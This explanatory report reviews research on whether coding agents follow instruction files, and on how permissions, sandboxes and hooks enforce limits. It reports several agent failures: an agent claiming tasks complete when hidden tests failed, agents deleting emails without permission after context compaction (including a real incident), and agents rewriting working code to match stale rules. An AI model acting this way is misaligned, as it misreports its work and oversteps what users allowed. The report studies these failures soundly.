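The 59.8% from real projects is an average over rules, while the 79.1% for project files in the test by Huang and colleagues is an average over occasions, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents do about 20 points worse in real use. In the shop's invented month, those two measures differed by 26 points for the same agent and the same work.

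The studies also covered different rules and used different evidence. Voria and colleagues could check only rules that leave traces in committed files. Truong and colleagues also had a record of everything the agent did, and 50.3% of the breaches they found in successful runs appeared only in that record. Huang and colleagues chose their final 60 tasks partly because they distinguished well between models, so the tasks may not be typical of everyday work.

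In real projects, developers can also distort measures of compliance. A developer may correct the agent before it commits, or throw the work away, and either would make the committed work look more compliant than the agent was. A developer may also tell the agent to ignore a rule once, and a checking program would then record a breach even though the agent did as it was told.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the tasks and scoring stay the same. The difference in compliance between rules that match an agent's default behaviour and rules that go against it, or between agents that found the rules and agents that received them, is therefore more informative than any of the headline percentages.

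None of the studies tested rules that people without technical training had written for themselves. Most of the rules came from software projects, and domain experts wrote the company handbooks. Huang and colleagues also ran 40 tasks outside programming, in areas such as customer support, marketing and financial analysis. The twelve models' average scores on these tasks ranged from 65.8% to 84.8%. That range is close to the one for coding, but the tasks and scoring method were different.

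The shop's owner could keep their own count of how often the agent follows each rule, but the count would take a long time to become informative for the rules that matter most. Even if the agent asked before each of the next ten deletions of customer data, its true rate of breaking the rule could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

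## Wording, length and conflicts: what changes whether a rule is followed

Guides to writing instruction files commonly advise keeping the file short, putting key rules first or last, using firm words and giving reasons. Anthropic, for example, recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md because longer files "reduce adherence". A fair test of such advice gives agents the same tasks and the same rule, and changes only the feature in question. Two experiments from 2026 did this with coding agents, one varying the layout of the files and the other the wording of the rule.

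### Layout made no clear difference

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a rule to begin every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or modified with the comment `// @tracked`. A program could easily check whether the agent had complied. Without an instruction file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the rule.

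The experiment varied four features of the files. The agent ran 50 times with each version, ten times on each of five programming tasks. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 working on one project. Including runs on a second project and with two other models, the study covers 1,650 sessions.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
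| Position of the rule in 250 lines | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, or with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after McMillan corrected for the number of comparisons. A null result can mean that a feature has no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The data favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for the contradictory rule. There was no such support for no effect of position or the number of files. For those two features, the experiment makes a difference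 of more than about six points unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

These results do not support keeping files under 200 lines to improve compliance, at least for files of up to 500 lines, or moving a rule to the top or bottom. The task mattered much more. Agents complied in 71.3% of functions when they built an analytics page and in 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The model mattered too. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet in 67.7%.

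The contradictory rule was also fairly mild. It asked for comments above functions and "never inside the function body itself", so an agent could treat the tracking comment as an exception to a general preference. A direct ban such as "never write `@tracked`" might have had more effect. The models are now several versions old, and adding a comment is much simpler than a task such as deciding what counts as unrelated refactoring.

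### More lines and more rules

McMillan tested longer files but always scored a single rule. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, varied the number of rules that applied to the same task. Eliav asked five models to write a short essay and follow between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with ten rules, 75.0% with twenty, 23.8% with forty and none with eighty. No model followed all eighty rules in more than 2% of essays.

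Some of this decline is expected, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with forty rules as with ten, about 77% of its forty-rule essays would have followed every rule. The actual share was lower, either because the model paid less attention to individual rules or because the essay became harder to write as the lists of required and forbidden words grew.

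In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints and found a similar pattern. Once there were seven constraints, the strongest model met all of them less than half the time. With eight constraints, a model that met each one about 41% of the time met all of them 5.7% of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the failures clustered, as they did in the handbook tests.

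Both studies tested single answers rather than long coding sessions, where most rules in a file don't apply to a given step. For example, the rules about publishing and customer data don't apply when the shop's agent edits the contact page. The number of rules that apply at once therefore probably matters more than the number of lines. If so, deleting unnecessary rules would improve compliance more than cutting a description of the project.

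Eliav also compared bullet points, plain text, prose and tables, and found none reliably best. Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were forty rules. Moving the rules from the system message to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues tested wording with almost the same tracking comment in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026). They took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had an instruction file and added the rule as the last line of that file. Each agent did every task three times with each of four wordings. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or modified carried the comment.

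| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, plus a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibitive: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

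The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in a harness called qwen-code. Wording made a statistically significant difference for three of the four models, all of which followed the conditional rule less often than either direct version. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition holds. Qwen3-Coder-Next hardly ever complied, whatever the wording.

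Giving a reason for the rule had no consistent effect on compliance. It made almost no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's from a very low base. The reason given was that an audit system used the comment to identify functions the agent had touched, which doesn't help an agent decide what to do. A reason might be more useful for a rule that needs interpretation, such as rule 7, but this experiment can't show that. Chakrabarti's work on file growth suggests that reasons also help whoever maintains the file later.

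The main limit is that the team wrote only one sentence for each style. The sentences also differ in length and vocabulary, so another conditional sentence might do better and another direct one worse. The prohibitive sentence is a particularly poor guide to prohibitions in general, because "never … without" is a requirement in negative form. By contrast, an agent can follow Rule 6, "Never run `npm publish`", just by not running the command. In the coding tests by Huang and colleagues, models broke prohibitions slightly less often than requirements.

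### Two sensible rules that clash

Rules in a file can conflict even if an agent reads every line carefully. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file and found afterwards that two of its lines could conflict. One line required any operation that can be retried, such as a payment, to be idempotent, meaning that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. To comply, the program had to require a unique key with each request. Another line required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The tasks did not specify keys, so the first line conflicted with both the second line and the task.

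Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys and applied it to operations that the task had not singled out. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, because the hidden tests never sent a key. Codex's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete although its work failed more than half of the hidden tests.

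Codex's reading of the file was defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of an ambiguous requirement. The hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own interpretation. Codex passed every test with a neutral file of similar length, so the content of the rules caused the failures. The result shows that a file can work well with three agents and cause a fourth to fail. It doesn't show how often agents would choose either side of such a conflict, because the clash was accidental and the failures occurred in six of twelve small projects.

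The shop's rules 3 and 4, which pull apart when the agent works in untidy old code, could divide agents in the same way.

### When the file contradicts the code

A rule can also conflict with the project it describes, usually because the code has changed and the instruction file has not. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a check of 356 public repositories, in which 23.0% had instruction files that mentioned code that no longer existed.

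When a written standard conflicts with working code, agents tend to follow the standard. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built projects in which the code did the opposite of what the standard said. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every disputed point, even when it called for worse code. For example, they followed a standard that stored money as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

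The team then measured the effect of a wrong standard. Agents wrote the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard but good examples in the code, and 0% with a standard that demanded the worse form. In these projects, deleting an outdated standard would have been better than leaving it in place.

*Stale Instruction Files* tested a remedy on 40 small Python projects, built for the study, whose instruction files specified one set of conventions while the code used another. For example, a file might specify the `print` command for progress messages when the code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, twice with the remedy and twice without it.

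Without the remedy, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file, while Codex mentioned it in only two. Codex also changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, breaking the project's original tests in 17 of them.

The remedy was one sentence in the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and every test passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4% of runs.

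*Stale Instruction Files* attributes the problem to the ranking of messages, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. The remedy's success fits that explanation, but the agent may simply take the file as how the owner wants the code to look, and old code as work that nobody has updated yet. One Claude Code reply described the existing modules as going "against CLAUDE.md".

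That second reading is sometimes correct, and the remedy doesn't allow for it. In the experiment, the file was always the outdated source. If the shop's owner has just decided to move from npm to pnpm, rule 1 is right and the code is out of date, but the extra sentence would tell the agent to keep using npm. It could also weaken rule 5 if somebody has already written passwords into the code. A more careful version would apply to descriptions and coding style but not to limits on the agent's conduct, though nobody has tested that wording. Asking for a list of inconsistencies is useful in either case, because the owner can then correct whichever source is wrong.

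### Fading during a long session

Developers often complain that an agent follows a rule at first and later stops following it. The rule may still be in the model's context but have less influence, or the harness may have removed it.

The evidence on the first possibility is mixed. McMillan found that with each further function the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. If compliance started at 80%, ten more functions at that rate would bring it down to about 69%. But the decline was steep in one task, milder in a second and absent overall in a third. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, which is early for a rule to lose its effect, and agents still complied in 55% of the functions after it. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it. The kinds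 of function that agents wrote also changed as sessions went on, which may account for some of the decline.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), written by developers of a coding agent, describes a similar problem. In its example, an agent is told to run the tests after every edit but stops following that instruction as the conversation grows. The developers had more success with short reminders at the relevant moment, especially when sent as user messages. This is based on practical experience, not a controlled comparison.

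Mohammadi and colleagues could not get an agent to stop following its rules over a long session. They stated sixteen rules once, then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials it followed every rule to the end, when the conversation had reached about 140,000 tokens, very roughly 100,000 words. Seven trials are few, but they show that agents don't inevitably follow rules less well as a session gets longer. An agent may be more likely to break a rule when writing many functions for one large task than when working through a series of small tasks.

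The second cause is better documented. It arises during compaction, when the harness summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarising model keeps what is needed to continue the task, and the task can continue without the prohibitions.

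Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it responded to a neutral message such as "continue" by deleting emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

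Across their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% of all user instructions survived. Differences in method could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues put a single instruction at the start of a very long conversation, often one assembled from separate conversations on similar topics, and mostly used small models to summarise it. Salle and colleagues studied real Claude Code sessions, so their figure is probably closer to what a user of a current coding agent would see.

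Wang and colleagues also provide some of the little evidence that firm wording helps. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of instructions that the summary kept from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarising prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Stating that the instruction applied for the rest of the session helped almost as much, but using both added little more. These results don't show whether firm wording makes an agent more likely to obey an instruction that is still in its context.

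Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so rules in that file are unlikely to be lost. A limit that the owner only types into the conversation, such as "don't touch the checkout page", is more easily lost.

### Two rules rewritten

The audit of the reflection chatbot in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* suggests that countable rules do better than vague ones like "Write clean code". The chatbot kept to its two-sentence limit in 72% of replies and used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions, so it followed these rules more reliably than the caution against being overly agreeable. The shop's owner could replace rule 3 with something countable:

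"In code you add or change, keep each function under 40 lines and store prices as whole cents."

The fuller version of rule 2 given earlier, in place of "Run the tests before you commit", contains an "if". Direct commands can say much the same:

"Run `pnpm test` on the final code before every commit. Commit only code that passes. Report any failure to me and wait."

| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
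| Replace "clean" with limits that someone can count | Some evidence, from a chatbot rather than a coding agent |
| State local choices, such as whole cents | Good evidence that written rules matter most where agents cannot guess the answer |
| Restrict rule 3 to code the agent adds or changes | Judgement. Dhuri's clash shows the danger, but nobody has tested this cure |
| Use direct commands instead of "if" | Some evidence, from one sentence per style |
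| Name the test command and say what follows a failure | Judgement, based on what earlier rule-writers left out |
| Keep both rules in the file | Good evidence that summaries lose instructions about how to work |

The new rule 2 still has to be conditional, because what the agent should do depends on the test results. The 40-line limit is a guess about what makes code clean. An agent could obey it by splitting one clear function into three confusing ones, so the owner should drop the limit if the code gets no easier to read. Neither rule needs capitals or a special place in the file. If a session has run for hours, the owner may do better to add "run the tests first" to the commit request.

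## Whether instruction files improve the agent's work

The shop's agent follows rule 2 by running the tests before every commit. Every run takes time and adds to the bill, but the owner benefits only if a test catches a fault that the agent would otherwise have committed.

Besides task success, researchers have measured running time, cost (the price of the text the model reads and writes) and how well the agent follows the project's conventions, such as recording each change in a changelog. An instruction file can improve one of these and worsen another.

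### Task success barely changes

The most direct test is to give agents the same tasks with and without a file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added instruction files. Each of four agents did every task with no file, with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command, and with the developers' file.

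| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Developers' files raised average success by 2.4 points and generated files lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant. Developers' files beat generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after correcting for the team's four comparisons. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real faults in popular Python projects, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points, which was also not significant.

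The paper's conclusions softened between versions. In the abstract of the workshop version, the team reported "no improvement" in success and concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. In the latest abstract, they write that instruction files do not "generally" improve success. They also drop the claim about harder tasks and add that the files are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices.

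*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects. Codex did all 17 and Claude Code did 15, for a total of 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without the project's instruction file and 55.6% with it. Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Letting the agents look up topics in a set of separate files didn't help either.

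Khatri estimates that any effect on success is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are uncertain because, by Khatri's calculation, an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The study is more informative about why agents failed. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents had made mistakes of design or execution, rather than lacked facts that a file could have supplied. In one task, the program had to renew its login credentials in advance, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A page about the project's style and structure would not have prevented this mistake.

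### Generated files repeat what the agent can find

Generated instruction files did worse than developers' files, which matters because many people let an agent write the first version of theirs. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that generated files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation. To check, they removed the documentation and ran three of the agents again. Without the documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

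That doesn't show that a generated file would help a beginner whose project has no documentation. The agents had generated the files before the team removed the documentation, so the files could include information from it. In a project that never had any documentation, the agent would have only the code to summarise.

Most of the generated instruction files described the project's folders, but these descriptions did not help agents find relevant files faster. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with an instruction file as without one, and one model took more because it kept searching for instructions it had already received.

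Information that an agent would not guess had a much clearer effect on its behaviour. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Rule 1 in the shop's file gives the same kind of information about pnpm. But following the files did not clearly improve task success, because a program can often pass its tests whichever tool installed its packages.

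### Faster in one study, more expensive in another

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency instead in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each change covered at most 100 lines across at most five files. With the file, the median running time fell 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell 16.58%. The median amount it read rose by about 3%, which was not significant.

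The researchers did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent that skipped a necessary check would still have looked efficient.

In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, generated instruction files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, averaged over the four agents. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and took two to four extra steps per task.

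Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs rose with Codex as well as Claude, and their Codex model came from the same GPT-5.2 family that Lulla and colleagues used. This counts against Khatri's suggestion that the two teams disagree because one studied Codex and the other studied Claude. The instructions in the files may matter more than the choice of agent, since telling an agent to test thoroughly adds work and warning it about a slow command can save work.

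Two results support this explanation. In one of Khatri's projects, the instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, so the finding is tentative. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Its costs fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench, and its success rate did not change significantly.

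This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since nobody has run both teams' tasks with the same files and measured time, cost and success together.

### Random rules did as well as expert ones

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, on tasks they selected to reveal one. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of the benchmark. They kept the 58 tasks that the agent solved once or twice, because a task that it always or never solves leaves little room for a file to make a difference. Including later experiments, the study took more than 5,000 runs.

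The agent solved 50.0% of the 58 tasks without rules. It solved 63.8% with good practices compiled by the researchers, and the same share with three files drawn at random from public collections. Rules for the wrong kind of programming (58.6%) did about as well as rules for the right kind (56.9%). Shuffling the sentences of popular files made no significant difference.

None of the seven kinds of file did better than no file by a statistically significant margin. The team relies instead on all seven having done better, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all seven use the same 58 runs without rules. If the agent happened to do badly in those runs, every kind of file would look helpful.

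Much of the 13.8-point gain could be due to chance, because the earlier run without rules may well have scored low by chance. In the team's next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without any rules. Compared with that figure, two of the seven kinds of file would score higher, one would score the same and four would score lower.

The experiments also concentrated on rules that could apply to any project, and the team left out the project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of those it had collected. So the results give little evidence on whether an expert's knowledge of a particular project beats random advice.

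### Does any text make an agent more careful?

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to priming, meaning that a page of structured instructions makes the model work more carefully and their content hardly matters. They suggest comparing full files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices". If they are right, the sentence should provide much of the benefit.

An easier way to refute the idea would be to repeat the runs without rules until the baseline is reliable. If the gap between runs with and without rules closed, there would be no benefit to explain. If it remained, researchers could try text of the same length that contains no instructions, such as a history of the project. If the history helped as much as a rule file, that would show that the benefit doesn't come from the instructions.

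Researchers could also measure whether priming makes an agent more careful. A primed agent should check its work more, and the extra checks should account for its extra successes. Gloaguen and colleagues found more checking but no clear gain in success. Their generated files were structured programming instructions, so they should have primed the agents at least as well as a random file from another project.

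That is evidence against a large effect on ordinary tasks, but it can't exclude a small one. The 58 selected tasks were 11.6% of the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues report that rules made no difference to the rest. A gain of 13.8 points on the selected tasks would therefore be worth only

0.116 × 13.8 ≈ 1.6 points

on the whole benchmark. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the margin of uncertainty (one standard error) on each agent's success rate was about three to four points, so a gain of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

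Selecting tasks this way also makes the results depend on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent, while the other always passed or always failed them. Tasks chosen because they show an effect in Codex may therefore not show one in Claude Code.

The four experiments' results conflict mainly on cost, and are more compatible than their headlines suggest. An instruction file could shorten small jobs, make long ones more expensive by requiring more tests, and help the agent complete a few borderline tasks, all without measurably changing the overall success rate.

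### Prohibitions and directives

Zhang and colleagues also tested which rules help. They gave the agent 18 good-practice rules at once on 35 of the selected tasks, then removed one rule at a time. They counted a rule as helpful if success fell without it. The table shows the seven rules whose removal changed success by more than five points, and the one closest to rule 3 in the shop's file.

| Rule | Form | Effect of having the rule | Net tasks gained or lost |
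|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | +20.0 points | 7 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | +8.6 | 3 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +5.7 | 2 |
| Write clear, readable code | Directive | 0.0 | 0 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | −8.6 | −3 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | −11.4 | −4 |
| Read existing test files | Directive | −14.3 | −5 |
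| Follow the existing code style | Directive | −14.3 | −5 |

The team found that all the helpful rules were prohibitions and all the harmful ones were directives. It concludes that people should tell agents what not to do, because a capable agent can already program and extra duties divert it from its task.

The pattern is striking, but most of it comes from a few tasks. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the team acknowledges that the effect would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The division between prohibitions and directives also loses significance if the cut-off is raised from five points to ten.

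Other results from the same study fit the conclusion poorly. Two other prohibitions, on unrequested documentation and on changes to the build settings, had slightly negative effects. When the team gave the agent each rule alone, the ban on new dependencies was among the worst, and the agent failed four of 17 tasks it had previously solved reliably. When the team removed the rule about refactoring, the list still contained two similar rules, to make "minimal, targeted changes" and to leave unrelated files alone, so it would be odd for the refactoring rule to account for 20 points by itself.

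The content of the rules may explain the pattern better than their grammar. The helpful prohibitions all keep the change small, which suits a benchmark of bug fixes, while several of the directives ask for extra work. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same requirement in both forms, for example "do not change unrelated files" and "change only files that the task requires". Without that test, the study is a weak reason to rewrite rule 2 as a prohibition.

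### What correctness tests leave out

The main objection to all this evidence is that people write most rules for purposes that correctness tests can't measure. The shop's rule 1 keeps everyone on the same package manager. Rule 7 protects customers, but an agent that deleted their records without asking could still pass every test of its code. It might score better than an agent that stopped to ask, because nobody would answer the second agent during the test and its unfinished task would count as a failure.

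METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents follow a project's conventions separately from whether their code is correct. Its tool, RepoNorm, searches a project for its working practices and writes them down for agents. The tests used three small, fast models and 121 tasks from six Python projects.

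| Model | Contribution conventions followed, without → with the rules | Tasks that passed all functional tests, without → with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 59.5% → 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 44.6% → 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% |

The written rules clearly improved how well agents followed contribution conventions, such as those for documentation, changelogs and style, but the gains in functional tests were not statistically significant. In one task, an agent working without the rules passed all 171 functional checks but left out the changelog entry that the project requires. Its work would have counted as a complete success in a study that measured only correctness.

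He and colleagues also gave the agents automatically written documentation describing the code, which changed compliance with contribution conventions by less than three points. So a generated file may help, but only if it states what the project expects, which a description of the code doesn't do.

With the rules, the best model passed the functional tests and satisfied every applicable convention in only ten of 121 tasks, compared with four without them.

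The objection is sound, but the owner pays for the whole file in every session, so a particular file's benefits still have to justify its cost. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the developers' files raised Claude Code's average cost from $1.15 to $1.30 per task. If the shop paid the same extra 15 cents, the file would pay for itself by preventing one $30 mistake in every 200 tasks. A rule that protects customer data could easily do that, but a long description of folders that the agent can list for itself may not be worth any extra cost.

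Conventions are also more useful to some people than to others. A changelog helps a team tell colleagues and users what changed, but a shop owner who works alone may never read one.

### Refactoring and clean code

Rule 4, "Do not refactor code unrelated to the task", has some support beyond the 20-point result. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short functions and asked models to repair them. In their example, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a bug that needed only one line corrected. When the researchers asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", a measure of unnecessary editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 points. Because this instruction is a directive, the result is another reason to doubt that prohibitions are especially effective.

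Keeping changes small is harder in whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (2026) examined 28 automatic repair systems and found that their median successful change was more than twice as large as the developers' own. It links the excess to design features such as repeated rounds of refinement, not to whether the prompts asked for minimal changes.

Much of the extra text may also be welcome. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. The researchers also removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the task's tests. About 11% of the blocks were unnecessary by this measure, close to the share in developers' own changes.

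The unnecessary code can be harmful. Of the blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error. An owner who can't read code would probably miss such a change. Agents wrote most of these blocks while making the fix itself, so a rule about *unrelated* code may not cover them. The owner could keep rule 4 and add the instruction that worked for Zhu and colleagues, though its effect on larger projects is uncertain.

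Little evidence supports Rule 3, "Write clean code". Its closest equivalent in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had no effect on task success. That alone doesn't show that the rule is useless, since clean code is supposed to be easier to maintain, not more likely to pass tests. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested such requests on four models and measured quality directly. When each model had one attempt, asking for quality increased the number of maintainability problems that automatic checkers found and barely changed the code's complexity or the ratings that other models gave it.

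*SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. Its agents had to keep extending their own programs, and instructions about quality improved the initial code, but the code still deteriorated as the agents added to it. That decline matters more than a tidy first version for a shop whose website will change for years, so the owner would lose little by deleting rule 3 or replacing it with limits that someone can check.

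## The difference between telling an agent and blocking it

Rules 5, 6 and 7 in the shop's file guard against damage that is hard to undo, so the owner needs to know whether anything would stop the agent from breaking them.

Every line of a CLAUDE.md file is advice, meaning text that the model interprets. Enforcement is a check that the harness applies before an action happens, whatever the model has decided.

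A case from February 2026 shows why the difference matters. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an OpenClaw assistant to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

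LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* adds that the failure happened during compaction. If so, the case resembles the email experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where agents deleted messages after a summary dropped the instruction to wait. A setting that made the harness ask before every deletion would not have depended on what the summary kept.

### Permission rules, sandboxes and hooks

Slides from UT Austin reduce the owner's choices to two questions about the agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Claude Code's permission rules cover both. Each rule applies to a tool, and often to a particular command, file or web domain, and determines whether the action is allowed, denied or requires the user's approval first. Anthropic says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

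Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. An owner who denies every `pnpm` command therefore can't use an allow rule to make an exception for `pnpm test`. In Docker's *Permissions*, allow rules come before ask rules, so an action that matches both goes ahead without a question, whereas Claude Code would ask.

A rule about a command matches the command's text. It covers the form the agent usually writes, but Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that must not depend on how the command is written.

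A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the commands an agent runs. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can change files in the project's folder but hardly anywhere else, and they need approval to contact a new web domain. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It doesn't cover the agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow the permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has chosen a setting that makes the program exit.

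A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command or after each edit. In an example from Anthropic, a hook checks the file the agent is about to change against a list of protected files, blocks the change if it finds a match and tells the model why. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen at a set moment, such as before every commit, so rule 2 is a good candidate for one. If a hook crashes, the action usually goes ahead unless the owner has configured the hook to block it.

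Hooks need code, but a user can ask Claude to write it. A user who can't read the code can still test it, for example by asking the agent to edit a protected file and checking whether the harness blocks the edit.

Some hooks send the decision to another model instead of applying a fixed rule. The harness enforces that model's verdict, but the verdict is the model's interpretation of a text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It classes model reviewers separately from fixed checks because a model may judge the same action differently another time.

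### How many security rules have a matching control

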